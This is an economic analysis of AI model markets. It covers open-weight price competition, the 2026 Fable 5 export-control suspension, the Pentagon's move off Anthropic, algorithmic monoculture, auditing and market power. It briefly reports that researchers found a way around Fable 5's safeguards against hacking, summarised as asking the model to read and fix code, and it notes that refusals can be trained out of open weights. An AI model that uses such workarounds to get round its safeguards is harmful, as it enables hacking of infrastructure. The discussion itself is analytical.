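Open-weight models limit what closed ones can charge for routine work such as translation, but have much less effect on the price of difficult programming. They also give an application developer an alternative if a provider cuts it off, because nobody can take back weights that people all over the world have downloaded. Surprisingly few customers used open-weight models in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 they were processing most of the tokens on two large services that connect developers to models, while closed models still earned most of the money.

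### How public weights lower prices

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open-weight models. A closed model usually has one seller, or a few that charge the same price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found five services selling Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, while 16 hosts competed to serve DeepSeek-V3.

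A host that did not pay to train an open-weight model only has to cover the cost of serving it. If one host charges $3 for a batch of requests that costs $2 to process, another can charge $2.50 and take its customers, so competition should push the price close to $2. But prices often stay well above cost. Demirer and colleagues found that 137 open-weight models had only one host in late 2025, and that hosts of the same model often charged very different prices, partly because some were faster.

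The effect on a closed model depends on how much better it is. A customer will pay the price of the open-weight model plus whatever the difference in quality is worth:

highest price of the closed model = price of the open model + (value of the closed model − value of the open model)

| Batch of work | Value with the closed model | Value with the open model | Price of the open model | Most the closed model can charge |
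|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising emails | $10.00 | $9.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Difficult programming | $100.00 | $60.00 | $0.50 | $40.50 |

If the two models are equally good, the closed one cannot charge more than the open one.

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which push down the price of older medicines while drug companies earn their profits on newer ones. Alderson expects that a huge number of customers would move to open-weight models if the leading developers suddenly raised their prices fivefold. The possibility of switching can therefore restrain prices even when few customers switch.

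### Cheap models that few people used

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for their scores on an index of eight benchmarks and for features such as the length of text they accept. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones of the same measured quality, or about 90% less with fewer adjustments. Yet the researchers describe open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens as "consistently below 30%". But their weekly figures show the share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December, after xAI released its cheap closed programming model. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models averaged 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue between May and September.

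Nagle and Yue estimated how much OpenRouter's customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open-weight ones wherever these were both cheaper and better. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost 18 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2, and Qwen scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%). They made the estimate using four benchmarks and three rules for picking the replacement (the best, the cheapest, or the best value). The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform, with a median of about 71%.

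OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated savings for the whole market by multiplying the median by $35.1 billion, their estimate of what customers spent on model APIs in 2025. They got $24.8 billion a year, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

The calculation assumes that customers care only about price and a benchmark score, that they can switch without expense or effort, and that OpenRouter's users resemble everybody else. It also assumes that hosts could have taken on all the extra work without raising their prices.

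The estimated size of the market is also doubtful. Nagle and Yue took a Menlo Ventures estimate to mean that customers spent $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025, and they assumed exponential growth. Demirer and colleagues describe Menlo's estimate as a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle, which seem to be annual rates. If they are, and the same growth continued, customers spent about $9.5 billion in 2025 and could have saved about $6.7 billion.

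Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open-weight models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year, because closed developers also sell cheap small models. Some customers could therefore have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, and may not have noticed that a better one had come out. The figure leaves out any effect open-weight models have on closed models' prices, and that effect could be worth much more.

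### The surge of 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that connects its customers' software to models from many developers. Open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the share had reached 56% by August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) puts it above 70% in October. The rise was slower among larger companies. Databricks, which sells data-management software, recorded an increase in the open-weight share from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

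| Where | Earlier share of tokens | Latest share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway | 11% (April 2026) | over 70% (October 2026) | 14% (August 2026) |
| Databricks' gateway | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | not given |
| US businesses in Menlo's surveys | 11% (2025) | 19% (September 2026) | 4% |

Vercel's August figures imply that a token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Databricks compares only the open-weight and closed models it hosts, so its figures exclude work that customers send directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. Lambert, who maintains a public collection of such statistics, calls them all "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

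Tunguz (2026) calculated in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that by mid-2026 open-weight models had about 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be matched to a named model. Most of the growth came from China. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. A year earlier, the weekly total was 7.2 trillion and only one Chinese model was among the top nine.

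Use of closed models grew even as their share fell. If they went from 75% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 to 20% a year later, the number of tokens they processed still grew almost eightfold. Open-weight models seem to have attracted much new work, including some that nobody would have paid a closed provider to do.

The surge is much harder to see among ordinary American firms. Ramp reported in July 2026 that 5.8% of businesses that pay for AI had used platforms serving open-weight and other models in June, up from 4.5% in January. The median user of these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business in the sample, so a small number of heavy users can account for a large share of tokens. Ramp's measure is a proxy for the use of open-weight models, and it presumably misses firms that get them through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud or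 inside another company's application.

### Have closed models become cheaper?

List prices give little sign that open-weight models limit the power of closed ones. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models were a median of 5.6 times as expensive as open-weight ones in November 2026, and that the gap had not measurably changed since 2023. The analysis did not adjust for quality. Ramp also saw no broad price cuts by the leading American developers by summer 2026, and took this as a sign that they were not losing much business.

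Closed developers tend to compete by improving their models rather than by cutting prices. Demirer and colleagues found that they rarely changed a model's price after launch and often sold its successor for the same amount, so customers got a better model for their money. Competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could explain this even without open-weight models. Nobody can observe what the three would charge if open-weight models did not exist, but the pressure from those models on the three companies' best models looks weak.

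### Why customers still pay more

Nagle and Yue listed ten possible reasons for the low use of open-weight models in 2025 but could not separate their effects. The events of 2026 make some of these reasons more plausible than others.

Benchmarks probably miss part of what customers pay for. According to a Chinese business press report, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money that OpenRouter's customers spent on writing code in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came second with 10.1%. These customers could try a cheaper model by changing a name in their requests, so most of them presumably knew what they were paying extra for. Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. Two models that get each step right 99% and 98% of the time look almost equal on single questions, but the first completes a hundred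 steps without a mistake 37% of the time and the second only 13%.

Customers moved easier work quickly. Vercel found that in July, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half while DeepSeek's more than tripled. The rapid change also suggests that switching costs were low, at least for new applications built on a gateway. They are probably higher for a company that has built its daily operations around one model. Fideres, an economics consultancy, compares switching in that case to replacing a company's main business software, where retraining and rebuilding connections cost more than the software itself. It adds that AI may eventually do much of that conversion work.

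Support and legal protection are harder to assess. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi, 2026) reports that the developer's identity explains more of the variation in price than benchmark scores do. Buyers may be paying for reliable service, a helpful contract or a familiar name, or for real differences in quality that the benchmarks did not capture. A hospital's lawyers may well prefer a large provider that can afford to pay if something goes wrong.

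Distrust of Chinese developers seems to be more about which company receives the data than about the model. Hardly any of Ramp's firms pay DeepSeek directly, yet Chinese models receive most of what American enterprises spend on open-weight ones. Most of these enterprises must therefore be using Chinese models on computers that don't belong to the developers. Nagle and Yue met organisations that did not understand this option and feared that foreign agents could intercept requests to a Chinese model even if it ran on the organisation's own machines. Running a model locally removes the need to send data to China, but the model could still have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations.

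### The lag and the hardware

Open-weight models restrain the price of a new closed model only once they have caught up with it. Nagle and Yue found that catching up on graduate-level science questions took an average of 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. According to NeuronFeed, a later Mozilla report listed scores on a widely used index of 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 61 for Claude Opus 5, the leader at the time. If a closed model stays current for a year, a 13-week lag means that no open-weight model matches it for the first three months, and its successor may be released before customers have finished switching. The real lag is longer if benchmarks overstate how good open-weight models are.

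Running a model privately is also expensive. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, has 550 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes of memory, which requires seven chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. If a hospital could rent a suitable server for $20 an hour, it would pay about $175,000 a year. If an outside host charged 50 cents per million tokens, the private server would be cheaper only if the hospital needed more than 350 billion tokens a year. Most customers are therefore better off with a host unless privacy matters more to them than cost. Hosts also need chips and data centres, so open weights do little to reduce the power of Nvidia or the cloud companies.

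### Will developers keep publishing?

A few companies make most of the open-weight models that customers use. DeepSeek's two leading models processed 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Seven of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December were Chinese, though they came from five companies.

These developers pay for training and then let other hosts undercut them, which is hard to sustain without another source of income. Nvidia can earn the money back by selling chips, but for most of the others the reward is less certain. Alderson notes that Meta did not release the weights of its newer Muse Spark models, that Alibaba increasingly offers models through its API first or exclusively, and that Moonshot has required very large users of one model to display its name. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its licence more permissive. If every developer stopped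 publishing, the existing weights would remain available, but within a year or two they would be competitive only for the easiest work. Customers also rely mainly on Hugging Face to find new weights, and Nvidia is buying it.

The main safety objection to open release is that it is irreversible. Anyone can train an open-weight model further to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot then watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, as it could with a closed model. This matters more as models get better at hacking or at giving advice on biological weapons. Supporters of open release reply that criminals can already get round the safeguards on closed models, so open release should be judged by how much extra harm it makes possible. They add that independent researchers can study open-weight models and that defenders can use them without a provider's permission. The reply is persuasive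 for models well behind the frontier, because defenders have already had months to prepare with stronger ones. It is weaker when an open-weight model gives attackers a new ability, which becomes more likely as open-weight models get closer to the frontier.

The Chinese government could also restrict releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Existing open weights would therefore be exempt, but officials might be able to delay or refuse the release of new models, which are not yet public. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs, so a Chinese developer that found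 licensing slow could still sell to foreigners through its own API. Anthropic and OpenAI would still face some price competition, but foreign customers would get another closed supplier instead of a model they could run themselves.

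## What are the risks of depending on a few closed models?

Many businesses pay more for closed models because these models do difficult work better, but the provider or a government can cut off their access within hours. Organisations that use the same few models may also make the same mistakes, and they cannot look inside the models to find out why. Providers may offer the strongest models only to selected customers. Having a second supplier protects a customer fairly well against losing access, but much less against the other risks.

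### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no way of checking its users' nationality. To record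 when access ended, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m. he got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model (Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it. Anthropic objected that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The order gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

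On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. Direct customers had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

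The simplest response for customers was to replace the suspended model's name with Opus 4.8 in their requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for software that called Fable 5 automatically, switch it to another model and record which model they used. It also warned that a replacement might need new checks under a company's data rules or its promises to clients. Few firms seem to have left Anthropic for good, since a larger share of the firms in Ramp's data paid it in October than in May. Those figures don't show how much work firms lost in June.

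Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, but the government could have sent OpenAI the same order. A European company that buys from two American providers is therefore still exposed to decisions made in Washington.

### Outages and retired models

Most interruptions have more ordinary causes. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. Engineers had installed a monitoring tool to improve reliability, but it overloaded the software that manages OpenAI's servers and locked the engineers out of the controls they needed to remove it.

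A provider whose service works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a customer can switch between two such providers and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. But failures are not always independent. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down on 4 June 2024, possibly because ChatGPT's users rushed to the other two. Two providers may also rent machines in the same data centre, so a fault there could take both down.

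When a company retires a closed model, its users permanently lose access to it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early programming model (today's coding tool of that name is a different product). Roughly a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and nobody would have been able to repeat their experiments without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers. A retired model's replacement is usually better on average, but it can be worse at the task a user needs. A hospital that has spent months approving the old version may find that the new one is worse at reading drug doses.

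### How the Pentagon left Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department found out how hard it is to replace a model built into an organisation's work. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company cleared for classified military networks. Its model Claude was the only language model publicly known to run there until early 2026, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

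Anthropic wanted its contract with the US Defense Department to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. The government also told every other federal agency to stop using them and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

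A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the military's networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, because it contained instructions and automated tasks that people had built with Claude Code. The Reuters story in Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), describes staff who went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others who delayed because they expected the two sides to settle. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

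Users experienced with Claude also had to learn the weaknesses of the model that replaced it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones the new model made.

The department moved faster than Saunders expected. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October (BBC report in Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*), about a month after the deadline. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He had led the failed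 negotiations with Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral judge, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several.

The courts have disagreed about the ban. On 27 August, a federal court in California set the designation aside, calling the government's evidence "slim". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the court had given too little weight to the danger of a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear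 that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. The government therefore banned a supplier partly because it feared losing access, and the ban took access away from its own staff and contractors.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, so a good applicant who applies to all five gets 4.5 offers on average. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five reject a good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use one model and it wrongly rejects the same applicants for each employer, the probability is one in ten, even though each employer is just as accurate and the average number of offers is the same.

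Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it mathematically in 2021 and found that sharing a hiring algorithm can harm employers, even when the algorithm is more accurate than their own staff.

In a small example of their argument, two employers each hire from the same three applicants, of whom one is outstanding, one decent and one poor. Both employers care only about getting the outstanding applicant, and a coin toss decides who chooses first. Each employer can rank the applicants with its own staff, who make independent mistakes, or with a shared model. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a staff ranking half as likely and a model ranking 0.45 times as likely. Staff therefore put the outstanding applicant first 57% of the time, compared with 61% for the model.

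| Chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Employer uses the shared model | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each employer does better using the model, whatever its rival does. Yet if both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, slightly below the 44.2% chance if both relied on their own staff. When the model ranks the outstanding applicant last, both employers miss them, whereas one employer's staff might spot someone the other's overlooked. The loss is tiny here, and it would disappear if the model ranked the outstanding applicant first 62% of the time. Applicants therefore probably have more to fear from monoculture than employers do.

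*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helped applicants find a suitable match but made results less predictable for those at high risk. It also cites research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about the same person, so employers could use different models without losing accuracy on average.

Copies of one language model make similar mistakes, though random variation in their answers keeps the mistakes from being identical. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between copies' errors on yes-or-no forecasts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for copies of a Llama model to 0.83 for copies of a Mistral one. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent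 ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

Whether more providers would help depends on how similar their models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had developed them. One likely reason is that they learn from much of the same text.

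More providers would therefore help less than the one-in-100,000 figure suggests. If the five employers' models produced one shared result half the time and independent results otherwise, about one in 20 good applicants would still get no offer.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can call models too similar without first deciding how often independent models would agree, and on which questions. Two models can both fail a question that almost everyone gets wrong without having anything else in common. This matters for explaining why models make the same errors, but an applicant whom every employer rejects is no better off if the cause is an unusual career rather than shared training data.

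A shared mistake is also easier to fix. If five employers use five different faulty models, someone has to find and fix each fault, while the provider of a shared model can fix one fault for all of them. But the provider first has to learn of the fault, and employers rarely find out when they have rejected a good applicant.

### What an auditor can learn through an API

An outside auditor usually has the same access as any customer, and can send pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, or repeat a test every month to see whether the answers change. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one similar request in 1,000 would produce one. A provider that handles 100 million such requests daily could still give almost 100,000 dangerous answers a day. The result also doesn't apply to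 other kinds of requests, such as those from a hacker who has spent weeks looking for a weakness.

An API test is much worse at explaining a change in a model's behaviour than at detecting one. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, which many people took as proof that the model had become worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, tried other numbers and found that neither version could do the task, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The Stanford and Berkeley researchers had detected a real change through the API but could not see what had caused it.

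Auditors with API access also cannot tell what text a model learned from, whether that text included their test questions, or whether they are getting the same model as everyone else. They depend on the provider for this information. Anthropic let the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release. None found a universal method of defeating the safeguards, but Anthropic said that somebody probably would eventually.

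*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they published 100 pieces of information, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
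| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score across all 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed their questions for the first time in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. A company can score highly by publishing a lot, even if nobody has checked what it published.

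IBM scored 95 for transparency, so secrecy isn't technically necessary. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses published more information than the rest, presumably because corporate buyers ask for it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release open weights but averaged only 30, so open weights don't guarantee openness about anything else.

Switching suppliers does not solve this problem if the new supplier is just as secretive. In the Pentagon case, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models the military moved to include Grok, whose developer, xAI, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score in the index, 14.

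### Who gets the strongest models first

According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic at first considered its Mythos models too dangerous for general release. From early April 2026, only a few organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding security flaws in software. The public got access to Fable 5 about two months later.

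There is a strong security argument for giving a software company early access to a model that can find flaws in its products. Criminals could use the same model to find flaws to exploit, but with early access the company can repair its software and send customers the update before they start searching.

Giving more organisations access makes misuse more likely. If each has a 0.1% chance of letting a criminal use its account, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with 100 organisations and 63% with 1,000.

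But the chosen organisations also gain a commercial advantage. A security company with access can offer clients a better inspection than its competitors, and a large software company can fix its products while a smaller rival's remain vulnerable. Some companies also get early access to ordinary commercial products. GitHub, which sells a programming assistant, praised Fable 5's performance "in our early testing" when the model came out, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*. Even a couple of months' head start matters, because the best model may lead the market for only a few months.

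The main obstacle to using Mythos 5 was getting approval to buy it. The model cost the same as Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. During the suspension the government had a say in who was approved, and from 26 June it allowed access only to American companies and agencies. For a few days, a German bank could not use even Fable 5, while an approved Californian bank could use Mythos 5 to check its software.

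Providers could reduce the unfairness and keep the security benefit by publishing their selection criteria, setting a date for reviewing the restrictions, and reserving places for the volunteers who maintain widely used free software. These volunteers often have no security budget, and a flaw in their code can affect thousands of companies.

### What customers can do about it

How different a backup has to be depends on what fails.

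| What happened | Another model from the same provider | A model from another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | Worked at once, but was less capable | Worked, because the order covered only Anthropic |
| OpenAI's outage in December 2024 | Failed too | Worked |
| Codex withdrawal | Worked for new projects, but could not reproduce old results | The same |
| Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | Banned too | Worked after months of approvals and rebuilding |

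A second provider would also have helped Windsurf, an application developer that Anthropic cut off for commercial reasons. The main cost is keeping the backup ready. If that costs a company $50,000 a year and its main provider is down for 44 hours that year, the backup pays for itself when an hour without a model costs the company more than about $1,100.

A backup that nobody has tried may not work. In a portability test, a customer runs its own tasks on its main model and the backup, using its usual instructions and connected software, and compares the results. Small differences take many samples to detect. If one model makes serious mistakes in 2% of patient summaries and the other in 3%, a hospital needs to check roughly 3,800 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger failures, such as ignoring the required format, will show up in the first few dozen.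 The hospital should also look at which records both models get wrong, because a backup that makes different mistakes is more useful as a second opinion.

Contracts help with planned changes. A customer can ask for a fixed version of the model, several months' notice before its retirement, and copies of the data and instructions it would need to move, though small customers may have to accept the provider's standard terms. Compensation for outages is usually a discount on the next bill, which is far less than a clinic loses by cancelling a day of appointments. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, since Anthropic had to obey the order.

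Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with an independent company that hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow would be much riskier for a frontier model, because the weights are among the provider's most valuable secrets and thieves would have another place to steal them from. The customer would also need expensive chips to run the model, and export controls could block the handover. Escrow is more realistic for older models that no longer give their developer an advantage. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to let customers keep using them.

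An open-weight model running on the customer's own machines avoids most of these difficulties, and it can be useful in an emergency even if it falls short of the most capable models. A hospital could keep a modest one for summarising records and postpone harder programming work until its usual model is available again.

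## What would market power do to prices and wages, and would regulation help?

The price of a given level of capability has fallen about a thousandfold in two years, so market power has not stopped language models from getting cheaper. It could still keep prices well above cost. One economic theory suggests that this would further hurt workers who had already lost their jobs to AI. Nobody has measured such harm yet, and several proposed remedies could also do damage.

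### A thousandfold fall

Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price on OpenRouter for a model about as capable as GPT-4, judging by benchmark scores, fell a thousandfold over two years, halving about every ten weeks. Du estimates that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a slower fall of about 90% in GPT-4's first 16 months, compared with 99% if prices had fallen at a steady thousandfold over two years. The estimates probably differ because they count different models as equivalent to GPT-4.

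Customers' bills have not fallen to match, because customers keep moving to better models. In 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million received, with no lasting decline. That year, the median benchmark score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Customers also use far more tokens. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

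Consumers get a lot of value from chatbots at current prices. *What is Generative AI Worth?* used online experiments to estimate how much Americans would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025, which implies a benefit of $172 billion a year. A provider with market power could take some of this benefit by raising its price, but the median was only $11.40, so a high price would drive most users away.

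Falling prices do not prove that a market is competitive, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. If ε is the percentage of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%, and c is the cost of supplying one more unit, the most profitable price is:

p = c × ε / (ε − 1)

When ε is 2, the price is twice the cost. If the cost falls from $100 to 10 cents, the price also falls a thousandfold, from $200 to 20 cents, and the seller's margin is still 50% of the price.

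Demirer and colleagues made the only careful estimate of ε by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day. When a host on OpenRouter raised its price by 1%, it processed about 1.11% fewer tokens. With this figure, the formula would give a price ten times the cost, but a comparison between hosts of the same model does not show how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising the price of Claude. Closed models cost the same everywhere and rarely change price, so ε is hard to estimate for them. The OpenRouter estimate is also imprecise (the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5), and part of the response comes from OpenRouter's own software, which steers requests towards cheaper hosts.

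The estimate is more informative about the market as a whole. A customer who leaves one host can use another, but if every model became more expensive, customers could avoid paying more only by using less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect a 1% rise in all prices to reduce total use by well under 1% in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, since a few dollars of tokens can save a programmer an hour. If so, a single owner of every model could raise prices and earn more while serving fewer requests. Customers are protected mainly by their ability to switch sellers, but *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) argues that differences between models already give providers some pricing power.

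### How displaced workers could lose twice

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have both served as chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Their 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describes a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. The country has two sectors, neither of which exports. One could be care homes and restaurants, and the other insurers and similar office businesses.

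An insurer employs skilled staff and clerks. If it adopts AI, it needs no clerks and pays the supplier a fee for each policy instead. The clerks look for work in care homes and restaurants, where each extra worker adds less than the one before, so their wages fall. No insurer takes this into account, because its own decision hardly affects wages. Insurers also don't consider that their fees leave the country.

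Lower wages also limit what the supplier can charge, because an insurer could go back to employing clerks. If clerks cost $5 a policy before AI and their wages then fall by a fifth, the supplier can charge no more than $4. Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest fees at which firms still use AI, and show that a monopolist typically charges those fees. AI then costs insurers as much as the cheaper clerks would, so they gain nothing by using it but have no reason to switch back.

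Suppose a clerk earned $1,000 a week and spent half of it on the products of businesses that now use AI. The clerk loses that job to AI and takes one that pays $800. While AI is cheap, those products cost 20% less, so what the clerk used to buy each week costs $900, and the new wage covers 89% of it. The AI supplier then raises its fee until the products are only 4% cheaper than before AI. The same purchases now cost $980, and the wage covers 82% of them. The insurers still don't rehire anyone, because AI remains cheaper than employing clerks. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In standard theories of automation, by contrast, displaced workers benefit when the machine becomes more expensive, because firms hire some of them back.

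For the country as a whole, they compare living standards with and without AI by multiplying three ratios:

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new national income / old national income)

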